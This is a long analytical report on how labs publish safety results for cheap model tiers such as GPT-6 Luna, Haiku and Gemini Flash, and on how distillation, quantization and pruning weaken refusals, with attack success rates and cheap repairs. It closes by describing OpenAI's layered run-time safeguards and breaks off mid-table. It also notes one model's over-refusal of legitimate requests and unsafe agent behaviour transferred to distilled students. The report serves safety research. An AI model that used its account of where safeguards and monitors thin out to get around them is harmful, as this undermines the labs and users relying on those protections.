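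*OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports that in May 2025 GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-4o mini for all ChatGPT users, including free users. It also reports that researchers had accused OpenAI of lowering its standards of transparency. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that GPT-4.1 offered no new kinds of input or output and was no more intelligent than o3. He said the safety considerations were substantial but different from those for frontier models. OpenAI also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results, and promised to publish such results more often.

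The results OpenAI then released were mixed. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 out of 1 on jailbreaks written by people but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, where GPT-4o mini and o3 did better. It scored 0.71 at following a developer's instructions when a user's message conflicted with them. Developers building products on GPT-4.1 had gone a month without this information.

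OpenAI said it did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because the model was not capable enough to require one. Saving money is unlikely to be the reason, since OpenAI already had safety results and only needed to write them up. The company may also have been in a hurry, as it released GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini within three days.

### OpenAI's small models since GPT-5

OpenAI began publishing safety results for even its smallest models with GPT-5 in August 2025, though it gave those models much less attention than the main ones. In the main text of the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported jailbreak and sycophancy results for the two full-size models, and deception results only for the full-size reasoning model. The small reasoning models appear there mostly in tests of factual accuracy.

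Those tests show why separate results for smaller models are useful. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the full-size reasoning model answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly when it could not search the web. The mini version answered only 22% correctly, but it answered just 26% wrongly because it declined about half the questions. A reader who knew only the flagship's error rate would probably have guessed that the smaller model made more errors. OpenAI gave no SimpleQA result for the mini version of its fast model, which was one of the models ChatGPT switched to when users reached their limits.

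The GPT-5.6 system cards gave the small models more prominence. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on June 26, when only a small group of partners had access to the models, and the full card on July 9, the day of the wider release. Both cards introduced Sol, Terra and Luna together, so customers who planned to use Luna could read about its safety before they could buy it.

The August update made Luna the default model for people on ChatGPT's free and Go plans, replacing GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI also made its reported results more relevant to these users in two ways. It ran the behaviour tests at the lowest reasoning settings in use, because most conversations use those settings. It also published its first dedicated results for users under 18, which covered both Luna and Sol on topics such as eating disorders, self-harm and sexual content.

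The update also made it harder to know which version of Luna a result described. OpenAI kept the July version in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, a separate part of ChatGPT, while the August version ran in ordinary chats. The August report distinguishes the two by month, but a business that looked up "GPT-5.6 Luna" could easily have read results for the wrong version.

In September, OpenAI reported on GPT-6 Sol and Luna in an appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 19 days after publishing the card for Astra, a flagship model. To save repetition, it referred readers to the main text for descriptions of most tests. But it described the two models' training in a single sentence, stating that they used the same types of data and training as Astra. For their safeguards, it referred readers to the GPT-5.6 card, so anyone who wanted to know how OpenAI protected its cheapest model had to consult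 both cards.

OpenAI's table of results against a fixed set of jailbreaks also omits GPT-5.6 Luna, though it includes GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. The new Luna did much better than the old Sol, but readers cannot tell how much it improved on the old Luna. OpenAI warned that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores against jailbreaks might come from a tendency to refuse too many requests, including legitimate ones. The warning is useful to the businesses the model is aimed at.

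OpenAI published a joint update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna on October 7 and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), about GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* also lists an addendum about Luna dated October 29 and a card for an image classifier, which is far from the position that only frontier models need a card. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered Astra and Sol together, so the second-tier model was now in the main text rather than an appendix. OpenAI did not release a GPT-6.2 Luna.

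### Luna before and after the price cut

OpenAI published two of the six Luna documents before it cut the model's price on July 30, 2026, and the other four afterwards. After the cut, it also added results from GPT-Red, its automated attacker, to the July card.

The range of topics also grew. In August, OpenAI added results for users under 18, and in September it added the behaviour tests it had built for Astra. It also gave GPT-6 Luna a score on the most realistic type of task in a test of how models handle cybersecurity requests while working as agents. It had no such score for GPT-5.6 Luna.

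The October update is the most revealing because it included a worse safety result for the model that OpenAI was giving away. The emotional reliance test for users under 18 measures whether a model encourages them to depend on it emotionally. According to 华尔街见闻, the report shows that Luna's score on this test fell from 0.927 for GPT-5.6 to 0.734 for GPT-6. If the score is the share of answers that met OpenAI's standard, the failure rate rose from about 7% to about 27%. OpenAI builds these tests from difficult cases, so failures in ordinary use should be much rarer.

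OpenAI published a poor result on its under-18 tests, which it had introduced only two months earlier and could have dropped with few people noticing. If competition leads labs to hide poor results, OpenAI would be expected to leave this one out. It also reported declines on self-harm, gore and sexual content.

The October figures also show why a new version of a small model needs its own results. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Luna scored better than its predecessor in five of the six under-18 categories and worse in the self-harm category, though that decline was not statistically significant. Parents who relied on that report would have had the wrong impression of the version that reached free ChatGPT users in October. The two comparisons may have used different versions of GPT-5.6 Luna and different reasoning settings, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

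Several things besides price changed between the July and September reports. OpenAI released new versions of the model, made Luna the default for free users and had Astra's tests ready to reuse. Any of these could have led the company to publish more. OpenAI presented the under-18 results as part of its work to make ChatGPT safer for teenagers.

Terra provides a rough comparison. OpenAI cut Terra's price far less than Luna's in July, yet published less about Terra than about Luna over the next three months. Apart from the GPT-Red results, it published nothing new on Terra until late October, probably because it had no new version to report on. OpenAI seems to publish when it releases a model, regardless of price changes.

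Sol is a better comparison in one respect, because OpenAI updated it alongside Luna in August, September and October. If price pressure had reduced safety reporting on Luna, the gap between reporting on the two models should have widened. Instead, OpenAI added the under-18 tests and most of the new behaviour tests for both models. It continued to leave Luna out of its most demanding tests, as it had before the price cut. But OpenAI also lowered Sol's price in August and September, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened without a price war.

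The Luna record is strong evidence that a steep price cut does not make a lab stop reporting on a model's safety. It is much weaker evidence that price has no effect on reporting, because OpenAI might have published more if Luna had kept its original price. The four later documents also all come from one company, which may have had a policy of publishing results with each release, so they are not independent tests.

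### Cheap models at other labs

Anthropic published a separate system card for Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, reporting the model's strengths as well as weaknesses such as less consistent refusals of questions about smallpox. A year later, it was still publishing both for the much cheaper Haiku 5.5, including the weaknesses on self-harm and the improved resistance to hidden commands that Pogorelec reported.

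Anthropic was similarly frank about its larger models. In the card for Opus 5.5, it reported that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared in one set of programming and computer-use tests. A lab that publishes bad results about a more expensive model as well as a cheap one is probably following a general policy rather than responding to the profit margin on one tier.

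Google publishes separate model cards for its Flash and Flash-Lite models. It published the card for the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash in the spring of 2025, about two weeks after releasing the model. The card showed that the model broke Google's content rules more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash did, by 4.1 percentage points for text prompts and 9.6 for images. The delay was not limited to cheaper models, since Google also published the card for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 16, about three weeks after releasing an experimental version on March 25.

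xAI published a model card more promptly for its cheap model than for its flagship. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card and published one six weeks later, after criticism from researchers at other labs. It released Grok 4 Fast in September, at one-fifteenth of Grok 4's input price, and published a card the same day. By then xAI had built the tests and written a card for Grok 4, so the second card would have been much less work.

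DeepSeek, whose Flash models put pressure on American prices in 2026, lets anyone download its models and has published detailed technical reports about how it built them. Its December 2024 report on V3 covers the model's design, training cost and test scores but has no section on safety testing. DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 reasoning model in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. Such results are especially useful for a downloadable model, because the companies that run it have to decide which safeguards to add.

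### An expensive model without its own results

In 2026, critics made a similar complaint about GPT-5.4 Pro, one of OpenAI's most expensive models, saying that the company had released it without safety evaluations. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the standard reasoning model, but it did not cover the Pro version. OpenAI may have tested Pro without publishing the results, but outsiders had no way to check.

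GPT-5 Pro was the full-size reasoning model running with extra computing power, which let it work on several lines of thought in parallel. OpenAI did not repeat the safety tests on it, and said in the GPT-5 system card that it considered the standard version's results "strong proxies" for those of the Pro version.

This reasoning is fairly convincing for behaviour, because the two versions come from the same training. It is less convincing for dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI used Sol's results to conclude that Luna was below the Critical level, it was reasoning from a stronger model to a weaker one. With a Pro model, the reasoning runs the other way. If *D* again stands for dangerous capability and *T* for a threshold, then

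*D*(standard) ≤ *D*(Pro),

so a finding that *D*(standard) < *T* leaves open whether the Pro version has crossed the threshold. If GPT-5.4 Pro works like GPT-5 Pro, the missing capability results matter more than missing results for a small model would.

A low price cannot explain this gap, because OpenAI charges far more for its Pro models than for its standard ones and could easily afford to test and report on them. The cases of GPT-5.4 Pro and Grok 4 suggest that labs leave out safety results for reasons that apply to all their models, such as haste or the belief that a similar model's results are good enough. A missing card for a cheap model is therefore weak evidence of price pressure unless the same lab regularly publishes cards for its expensive ones.

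### Independent ratings

Few outside transparency ratings rate a lab's small and large models separately. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, one of the best-known, gave each company a single score, so it could not show whether a lab was more secretive about its small models.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin does rate the tiers separately, grading the summaries of training data that European law requires. AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) gave OpenAI's summary for Luna 68% for transparency, a C+, and 48% for usefulness, a D+. OpenAI lost marks mainly for being general where the official template encourages detail. The section on public data sources scored only 8% for usefulness.

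AIAL could not find a summary equivalent to Luna's for Sol or Terra. On this measure, OpenAI was more open about its cheapest model than about its flagship. The grades concern training data, not safety tests. AIAL did not establish why only Luna had a summary, which OpenAI had last updated on July 23, a week before it cut Luna's price.

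## What distillation and compression do to safety training

When a lab distils its flagship into a cheaper model, the flagship's safety training may not carry over with its skills. It often didn't in experiments on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers have repaired such models with a thousand examples and less than an hour of training. So if distillation has made a commercial small model less safe, computing costs are unlikely to explain why the lab hasn't fixed it.

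### How a student copies a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one. Distillation in its classic form trains the student to give the same probabilities as the teacher. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) × ln(*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)),

where *p*(*x*) is the teacher's probability for token *x*, *q*(*x*) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly.

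Suppose a user asks for something harmful, and only three tokens could begin the reply.

| Token | Teacher | Student | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.529 |
| "Sure" | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.054 |
| "The" | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.073 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.402 |

Training adjusts the student's parameters to lower the total. If the student's probabilities move to 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, the divergence falls to about 0.015, and the student will now usually refuse this request.

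A cheaper method trains the student only on the teacher's finished answers, which it learns to predict token by token. If the teacher wrote "Sorry" and the student had given that word a probability of 0.50, the student's loss at that step is −ln 0.50, or about 0.69. The probability the teacher gave "Sure" doesn't affect the loss. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains that over many samples this amounts to the same objective as matching the teacher's probabilities. Because the method doesn't need those probabilities, it also works for an outsider who can only buy answers.

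With both methods, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, so it gets no training in how to continue after a mistake that the teacher would never make. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer itself and the teacher scores every token. The scoring usually swaps *p* and *q* in the formula, which gives 0.70 in the example. The student receives a penalty of ln(0.30 / 0.02), or about 2.7, for writing "Sure" and a reward of about 0.6 for writing "Sorry".

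Immediate feedback from the teacher model should help with refusals, since the student gets it as soon as it starts to comply with a harmful request. But in an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treated a trick question as plain arithmetic, and the teacher penalised the phrases that led to the mistake but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. A teacher might likewise not penalise the second half of a harmful answer if it follows predictably from the first.

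On-policy distillation also takes little compute. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a practical alternative to reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the Chinese developer Qwen, whose small model scored 67.6% on a mathematics test after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation.

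The tenfold saving matters for safety because developers often do part of their safety training during reinforcement learning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B skipped all the reinforcement learning stages that its much larger teacher went through. OpenAI, by contrast, gave its small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B explicit safety training, which taught it to reason about written safety policies.

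### Why refusals depend on the training prompts

Distillation averages the mismatch between student and teacher over the training prompts, so a request that is missing from the data doesn't affect the loss. Suppose the prompts are all mathematics problems and invoices, none of which call for a refusal. A student that would refuse every dangerous request and one that would refuse nothing can both match the teacher perfectly on this data, and they would have the same loss.

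A student model generalises from its training examples, so if it learns to refuse questions about one poison, it will probably refuse questions about another. But training it on thousands of prompts where the right response is to comply may also make it more compliant in general, even if it had safety training before.

The dataset DeepSeek used to distill its R1 reasoning model shows how few refusals such a dataset may contain. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 804,745 examples, about 75% of them in mathematics and code and 22% in general tasks such as writing and translation, and lists no safety category. The general examples are much shorter than the others, so they make up only about 6% of the tokens. They may include some refusals, because DeepSeek reused material from an earlier model.

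DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data for R1 included 12,000 questions about harmlessness. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* notes that DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on the student models distilled from R1 and documented no safety training for them.

### Distilling harmless data

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a student model with safety training learns from harmless data alone. The experiments used three teacher-student pairs from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with teachers of 7 to 9 billion parameters and students of 2 to 3 billion. Each student trained on about 15,000 ordinary instructions, with a loss that gave equal weight to matching the teacher and to predicting the reference answer.

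They also trained each student on the same data without a teacher. The table shows the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer) on the test where distillation did the most damage to each model.

| Student | Test | Before | Trained without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
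| Qwen 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Training Gemma and Qwen on thousands of harmless instructions weakened their refusals by almost the same amount whether or not a larger teacher model supplied the probabilities. Only the Llama student lost much more with a teacher. Much of the damage attributed to distillation may therefore come from any further training that leaves out safety examples. The losses were much smaller on some other tests. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, no distilled student's rate rose by more than six percentage points.

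Formatting had a large effect. Chat models normally receive text with markers that show who is speaking. When Budathoki and colleagues left these markers out during distillation, Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose only to 19.2%, and Qwen's on HarmBench stayed at 17.8%. Llama's still rose to 29.8%. The students also improved less at ordinary tasks. The Llama student's usefulness score rose from 19.8 to 24.8 without the markers and to 29.0 with them.

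In Budathoki and colleagues' experiments, large safety losses appeared only when the teacher and student used the same format, which is how a developer would normally run a distillation. When the formats differed, the attack success rate changed by less than three percentage points on both tests they reported, whichever model had the markers. These figures suggest a more complicated explanation than the paper's conclusion that the student's format is the main cause.

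The trade-off with usefulness is one way competition can affect safety through distillation. A lab that markets a small model by its test scores has a reason to choose the highest-scoring recipe, and in this experiment that recipe also damaged refusals the most.

### Copying refusals in ten languages

Adding harmful prompts to the training data does not guarantee a safer student model. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach three open models to refuse harmful prompts as OpenAI's o1-mini does. They sent o1-mini about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained the students on its replies. They tested the students on 3,150 different prompts, also in ten languages, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

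All three students gave more harmful answers than before, although o1-mini itself had failed on only 3.1% of the prompts.

| Student | Before | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's increase was too small to be statistically significant, but the other two increases persisted across repeated training runs. Rates also rose by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points in three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters.

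The last column of the table suggests a cause. Only 57% of o1-mini's replies were simple refusals. Another third were what Zhang, Liu and colleagues call boundary examples, in which the teacher discussed a sensitive subject carefully without giving harmful help. A student model trained only on the finished replies may learn to discuss the subject without learning where to stop. When the researchers removed these examples, Llama and Qwen ended up safer than before distillation. Gemma still became less safe, so the boundary examples don't fully explain the problem.

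This is a problem for labs that have moved away from flat refusals, as OpenAI has with safe-completions, because their newer answers probably resemble the boundary examples. A small model trained only on samples of such answers could learn to be helpful without learning to judge what is safe to say. That is a good reason to train small models directly for safe behaviour, as OpenAI did with its small GPT-5 models.

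The results also varied by language. The test included Swahili and Javanese, which were absent from the distillation data. Qwen became more fluent in these languages but also less safe, because some answers that had been nonsense were now coherent and harmful. Llama's rate of harmful answers in the same two languages fell by about three percentage points. A lab therefore cannot assume that a refusal learned in English will or won't carry over to other languages.

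Other methods can transfer caution with fewer side effects. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses on-policy distillation from a teacher that was pushed to refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The students behaved more safely but did not start refusing the 805 harmless instructions in the test.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released six models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and several groups have compared them with related models. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested five of the distilled models on 1,033 harmful prompts from four collections. They compared each with the Instruct version of the same model family, which had ordinary safety training, and then trained the distilled models on 1,000 safety examples to make them safer. The middle columns show the share of safe answers, averaged over the four collections.

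| Student | Instruct version | Distilled from R1 | After repair | Reasoning score before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 81.6% | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2, 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 80.7% | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4, 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 85.0% | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3, 55.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 86.5% | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2, 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 88.0% | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8, 76.1 |

The gap between the Instruct and distilled models narrows from 46 percentage points for the smallest student to 20 for the largest. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that DeepSeek built at least the 7B and 8B students from versions of Qwen and Llama without the Instruct training, so distillation could not have erased that safety training in these students. Their low scores show how a model behaves when its developer trains it to reason but not to be safe.

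The 70B student is a better test of whether distillation erases safety training, because DeepSeek made it from a Llama 3.3 model that already had that training. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the student with Llama 3.3 and with R1, the model it learned from. The student gave safe answers less often than either model in two sets of tests. On AIR-Bench, which draws on government regulations and company policies, 46.0% of its answers were safe, compared with 52.9% for Llama and 51.6% for R1. In tests of running code, the share was 43.2%, compared with 70.4% for Llama and 49.6% for R1.

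On requests for help with cyberattacks, the student gave safe answers 22.3% of the time, compared with 7.4% for R1 and 27.1% for Llama, so it seems to have kept some of Llama's caution. Its unsafe answers were more useful to a wrongdoer than Llama's, probably because it had learned to reason better. A small model that gains skill through distillation may therefore need more safety training than the model it replaces, just to keep the risk the same.

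*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested all six students in Chinese and found mixed results. Four became worse at recognising risky content in multiple-choice questions, with the largest fall in the 14B model, from 91.6% to 81.9%. Two improved, including the 8B Llama model, which rose from 69.2% to 76.5%. When the researchers asked risky questions directly, the share of harmful answers fell in four of the six models. It dropped from 15.8% to 7.1% in the smallest model but rose from zero to about 1% in the 14B and 32B models.

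Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest that the small models had little knowledge of safety or Chinese to begin with and gained some of both from R1's data. This fits the general pattern that distillation makes a student model more like its training data, which can make the model more or less safe depending on how safe it was before.

### What a repair costs

R1 wrote the safe answers that Wang and colleagues used for their repair. They collected 40,961 harmful requests, wrote a safety policy for each of eight categories, and had R1 reason through the relevant policy before answering. GPT-4o graded the results, and the researchers kept 1,000 of the best. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) also describes a repair that used reasoning R1 wrote when instructed to behave safely. R1 could evidently produce good refusals, but the distilled models didn't learn to because DeepSeek's training data included few requests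 that called for one.

The training took 45 minutes for an 8B model on eight A5000 chips, or six GPU hours. Even at $2 per GPU hour, the upper price assumed earlier for the more powerful A100, it would cost $12.

The repair appears to have taken less than 1% as much training as distillation. Wang and colleagues made five passes through their 1,000 examples, while DeepSeek's students made at least one pass through 804,745. If the examples are of similar length, the repair took at most 0.6% as much training. Qwen's on-policy distillation of a model of the same size took 1,800 GPU hours, so the repair's six hours were about 0.3% of that, although the chips may have differed.

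Preparing the data was probably more expensive than training on it. R1 had to answer all 40,961 requests, equal to about 5% of the number of examples in the distillation set. But a lab pays for the data only once and can use it on every tier. Wang and colleagues used theirs on five models. Zhang, Lei and colleagues used a larger set of about 50,000 examples, roughly 6% of the size of the distillation set. Their repair raised average accuracy at recognising risky content by 10.7 percentage points and refusals by 18.4, with no significant loss of reasoning ability.

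The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. The smallest student gave safe answers 90.3% of the time after training on 1,000 examples from STAR-1, but only 71.3% of the time after training on 40,000 from SafeChain, an older safety collection. Including the reasoning in the examples also mattered. When Wang and colleagues deleted it and kept only the final answers, the smallest student gave safe answers just 54.1% of the time.

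A repair can also make a model less attractive to customers. Reasoning scores fell by about one point on average and by three points in the 7B model. The repaired models also refused too many harmless questions that sounded dangerous. With up to 915 harmless examples added, two of the models answered 78.1% of such questions, up from 68.9%, but their average safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. For a lab in a price war, losing a few points on a well-known benchmark could easily matter more than the computing cost of the repair.

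Some repairs add a cost to every token. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) describes a way to transfer the judgement of a separate safety model into a short learned prefix, which the main model processes with each request. This adds less than 10% to the computing cost, which is far cheaper than running two models. On a tier with thin margins, however, a permanent increase of that size is a bigger burden than a one-time cost of $12.

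Inexpensive repairs to a model's safety may also fail to last. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) tested how well distilled safety survives later training. Attacks on a student model that had learned from sampled answers succeeded 0.31% of the time at first, but 15.47% of the time after further fine-tuning. Safety lasted better when the teacher had learned it during pretraining and the student learned on-policy, from answers it generated itself. Losing safety in later training matters most for open-weight models and for commercial models that customers can fine-tune.

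None of these estimates include testing. OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 took over 100,000 times as many GPU hours as repairing the 8B model. If a distilled model goes on sale with weak refusals, its maker is more likely to have skipped testing for them, or run out of time to test, than to have left them unfixed to save money.

### Hidden traits and removed capabilities

Filtering the training data does not always control what a student model learns. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises an experiment from *Subliminal Learning* (2025), in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models.

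This transfer depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. When both start from the same parameters, a small step toward the teacher's outputs on one subject also tends to move the student toward the teacher on others. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general the effect is. It attributes the transfer to LoRA, a training method that uses fewer resources because it leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If that is right, the finding may not apply to a lab that trains all of a student's parameters.

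A student model can pick up unsafe behaviour in the same way as a love of cats. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports experiments in which a student learned from an unsafe agent's actions after the researchers had filtered out the unsafe examples. Unsafe behaviour still rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. In another, where the agent's commands were executed, it was 20.0 points higher than in a comparison model. The student's scores on general tests stayed close to normal, so a lab that tested only its skills would have missed the problem. Results varied widely between training runs, and an attempt failed to pass on behaviour that appeared only after a trigger.

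*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) says that evaluations of distilled models tend to check whether skills transferred but not whether safety did. The danger of hidden transfer is probably modest for most cheap tiers, because a smaller model cannot start from the same parameters as a larger one. The danger would be greater if a lab used one version of a small model to train the next.

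The student's starting point can also help safety. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) examines unlearning, which is training meant to remove a capability from a model. Current methods mostly hide the capability, and a little further training brings it back. Lee and colleagues found that much of the hidden capability did not transfer when they distilled the treated model into a new student with random parameters.

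In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model, with 100 million parameters, on English and Korean, then used three methods to suppress its Korean. In another, they suppressed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. They tried to restore the lost skill with up to 500 steps of training. The treated models recovered it quickly. Students distilled from them took much longer, and some were nearly as slow as a model that had never seen the material.

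Lee and colleagues also showed why the fresh start matters. They trained two students to imitate a model that had never learned the unwanted skill. One student started from a model that had the skill, and the other started from random parameters. Both ended up with almost the same outputs as the model they imitated, but the first relearned the skill quickly and the second did not. Training a student to match a safe model's behaviour therefore did not remove a skill the student already had.

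Starting from scratch takes a lot of computing power, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the treated model with random noise and repairing it by distillation. Adding more noise made the removal more durable, but the repair then took more computing power. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computing power. It also made unlearning more durable on a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction.

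These results have the same explanation as the missing refusals. A fresh student learns only what is in the teacher's answers, so it can miss dangerous skills as well as good habits. A lab could use this by removing weapons knowledge from a flagship before distilling it, which might make the cheap tier harder to misuse than the flagship. But the benefit would disappear if the student had already learned the same information from its own training on text.

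### Lower precision and pruning

Quantization, which lowers a model's numerical precision, usually involves no new training. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values. Eight bits allow 256, four allow 16 and two allow four. Rounding the parameters slightly changes the model's probabilities each time it picks a word. A model that gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.90 as the first word of its reply will almost certainly still refuse, but one that gives it 0.51 may not.

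*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) found no clear change in safety behaviour in any of the 8-bit models it tested. Some 4-bit versions of two 3B models from the Qwen and Llama families did change, but each only under certain test conditions. The paper also cites Razan and Shivam (2026), who found that the refusals most likely to break were those that were weakest in the full-precision model.

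The method of rounding can matter as much as the number of bits. The same paper describes an audit by Kadadekar (2026) in which some 4-bit methods and formats with two to three bits changed refusal rates by up to 57 percentage points. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, never changed them by more than three points. In other work, failures at two bits were concentrated in the smallest models. *Silent Alarm* (2026) adds that quantization can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them, so the number of bits alone does not predict the result.

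The safety loss is therefore likely to be negligible at eight bits, and often at four if the developer chooses the format well and the original model refused reliably. OpenAI's framework exempts lower-precision versions of models below High, which makes sense for dangerous capabilities because rounding is unlikely to increase them. The exemption is less convincing for refusals, which a lab can check by running its automated tests on the version it sells.

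Pruning removes parameters, usually those that seem to contribute least. Developers may judge contribution by performance on ordinary tasks, where refusals hardly matter, and so remove parameters that safety depends on. Wei and colleagues (2024) found that the parameters most important for safety made up about 3% of the models they studied, and that removing them destroyed safety while leaving general usefulness largely intact. The researchers targeted those parameters deliberately, so ordinary pruning would do less damage. Still, Hong and colleagues (2024) found that models lost much more trustworthiness when half their parameters were pruned than when they were quantized to four bits. Developers often retrain a pruned model by distillation, and they could include safety examples in the same data.

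### Copying a rival's model

An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier labs, distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation, in which an outsider copies a model without permission. Both can use the same mathematics, but the outsider has fewer ways to keep the resulting model safe.

A lab that distils its own flagship can see all of the model's probabilities and hidden reasoning, and already has its safety training data. An outsider usually sees only finished answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues faced this limit with o1-mini, which does not reveal its probabilities. An outsider who wants to copy refusals also has to send thousands of harmful requests, which could easily get the account banned. Questions about mathematics and code attract less attention and transfer the skills customers pay for. Adversarial distillation is therefore likely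 to copy a model's capabilities but not its safety behaviour.

Outsiders who copy a model could also add to the price pressure on the original lab, because they avoid much of the cost of developing those skills. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) mentions media reports that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but that it did not deliberately add such material in the final phase of that training.

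DeepSeek owned R1 and was entitled to distil it, yet its students had some of the weakest refusals in these studies, so permission alone does not make a student safe. The students lacked safety training after distillation, and an outsider could also add that training for a few dollars.

### From open models to commercial tiers

Commercial small models probably lose less safety than these experiments suggest. Most of the students had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the gap in Wang and colleagues' results shrank as model size increased. Budathoki and colleagues trained on only 15,000 examples, all of them harmless, whereas a frontier lab can mix in as much safety data as it likes. The researchers also tested models without the safeguards that surround a commercial product. DeepSeek rates R1's safety as moderate by itself and considerably better with its risk control system running.

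Frontier labs also train and test their small models for safety separately, and some of those models do better on particular tests than larger models in the same family. An attack success rate of 40% for a distilled Llama model therefore can't be used to estimate the rate for Gemini Flash, let alone Luna or Haiku, which may not be distilled.

The dependence on training prompts should carry over, because it comes from the loss function, not the model's size. If a commercial student has gaps, they are most likely in situations that its safety data covers thinly. These could include less common languages, very long conversations, or programming tasks where the model acts as a subagent. The flagship may handle all of these well, so a lab can find the gaps only by testing the student itself.

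## Classifiers and monitors on cheap models

OpenAI gives Luna fewer run-time safeguards than its larger models, and Luna's lower capability explains much of the difference. When OpenAI began monitoring customers' AI agents for unauthorised actions in September 2026, it announced this only for its flagship. Running costs are a more likely reason for this second difference. Anthropic gives its cheapest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5, which costs 50 times as much per token.

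### How GPT-5.6 handles a risky request

Suppose a user asks GPT-5.6 why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. A vaccine researcher might need this help, but so might someone trying to make a weapon. OpenAI puts several safeguards between such a request and a harmful answer:

1. The model may refuse, because OpenAI trained all three GPT-5.6 models not to give dangerous help.
2. A fast topical classifier checks whether the conversation is about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, the conversation goes to a second check.
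3. This second check is a reasoning monitor, a language model that compares the answer with a detailed list of threats. It blocks the answer if the risk is high.
4. On Sol and Terra, activation classifiers can also pause the text if a harmful answer seems to be forming, while a separate check decides whether to block it.
5. If an account keeps making such requests, OpenAI may review it, automatically at first and sometimes by hand. It can then block more of the account's requests, restrict its access or close it.

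| Safeguard | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Standard topical classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
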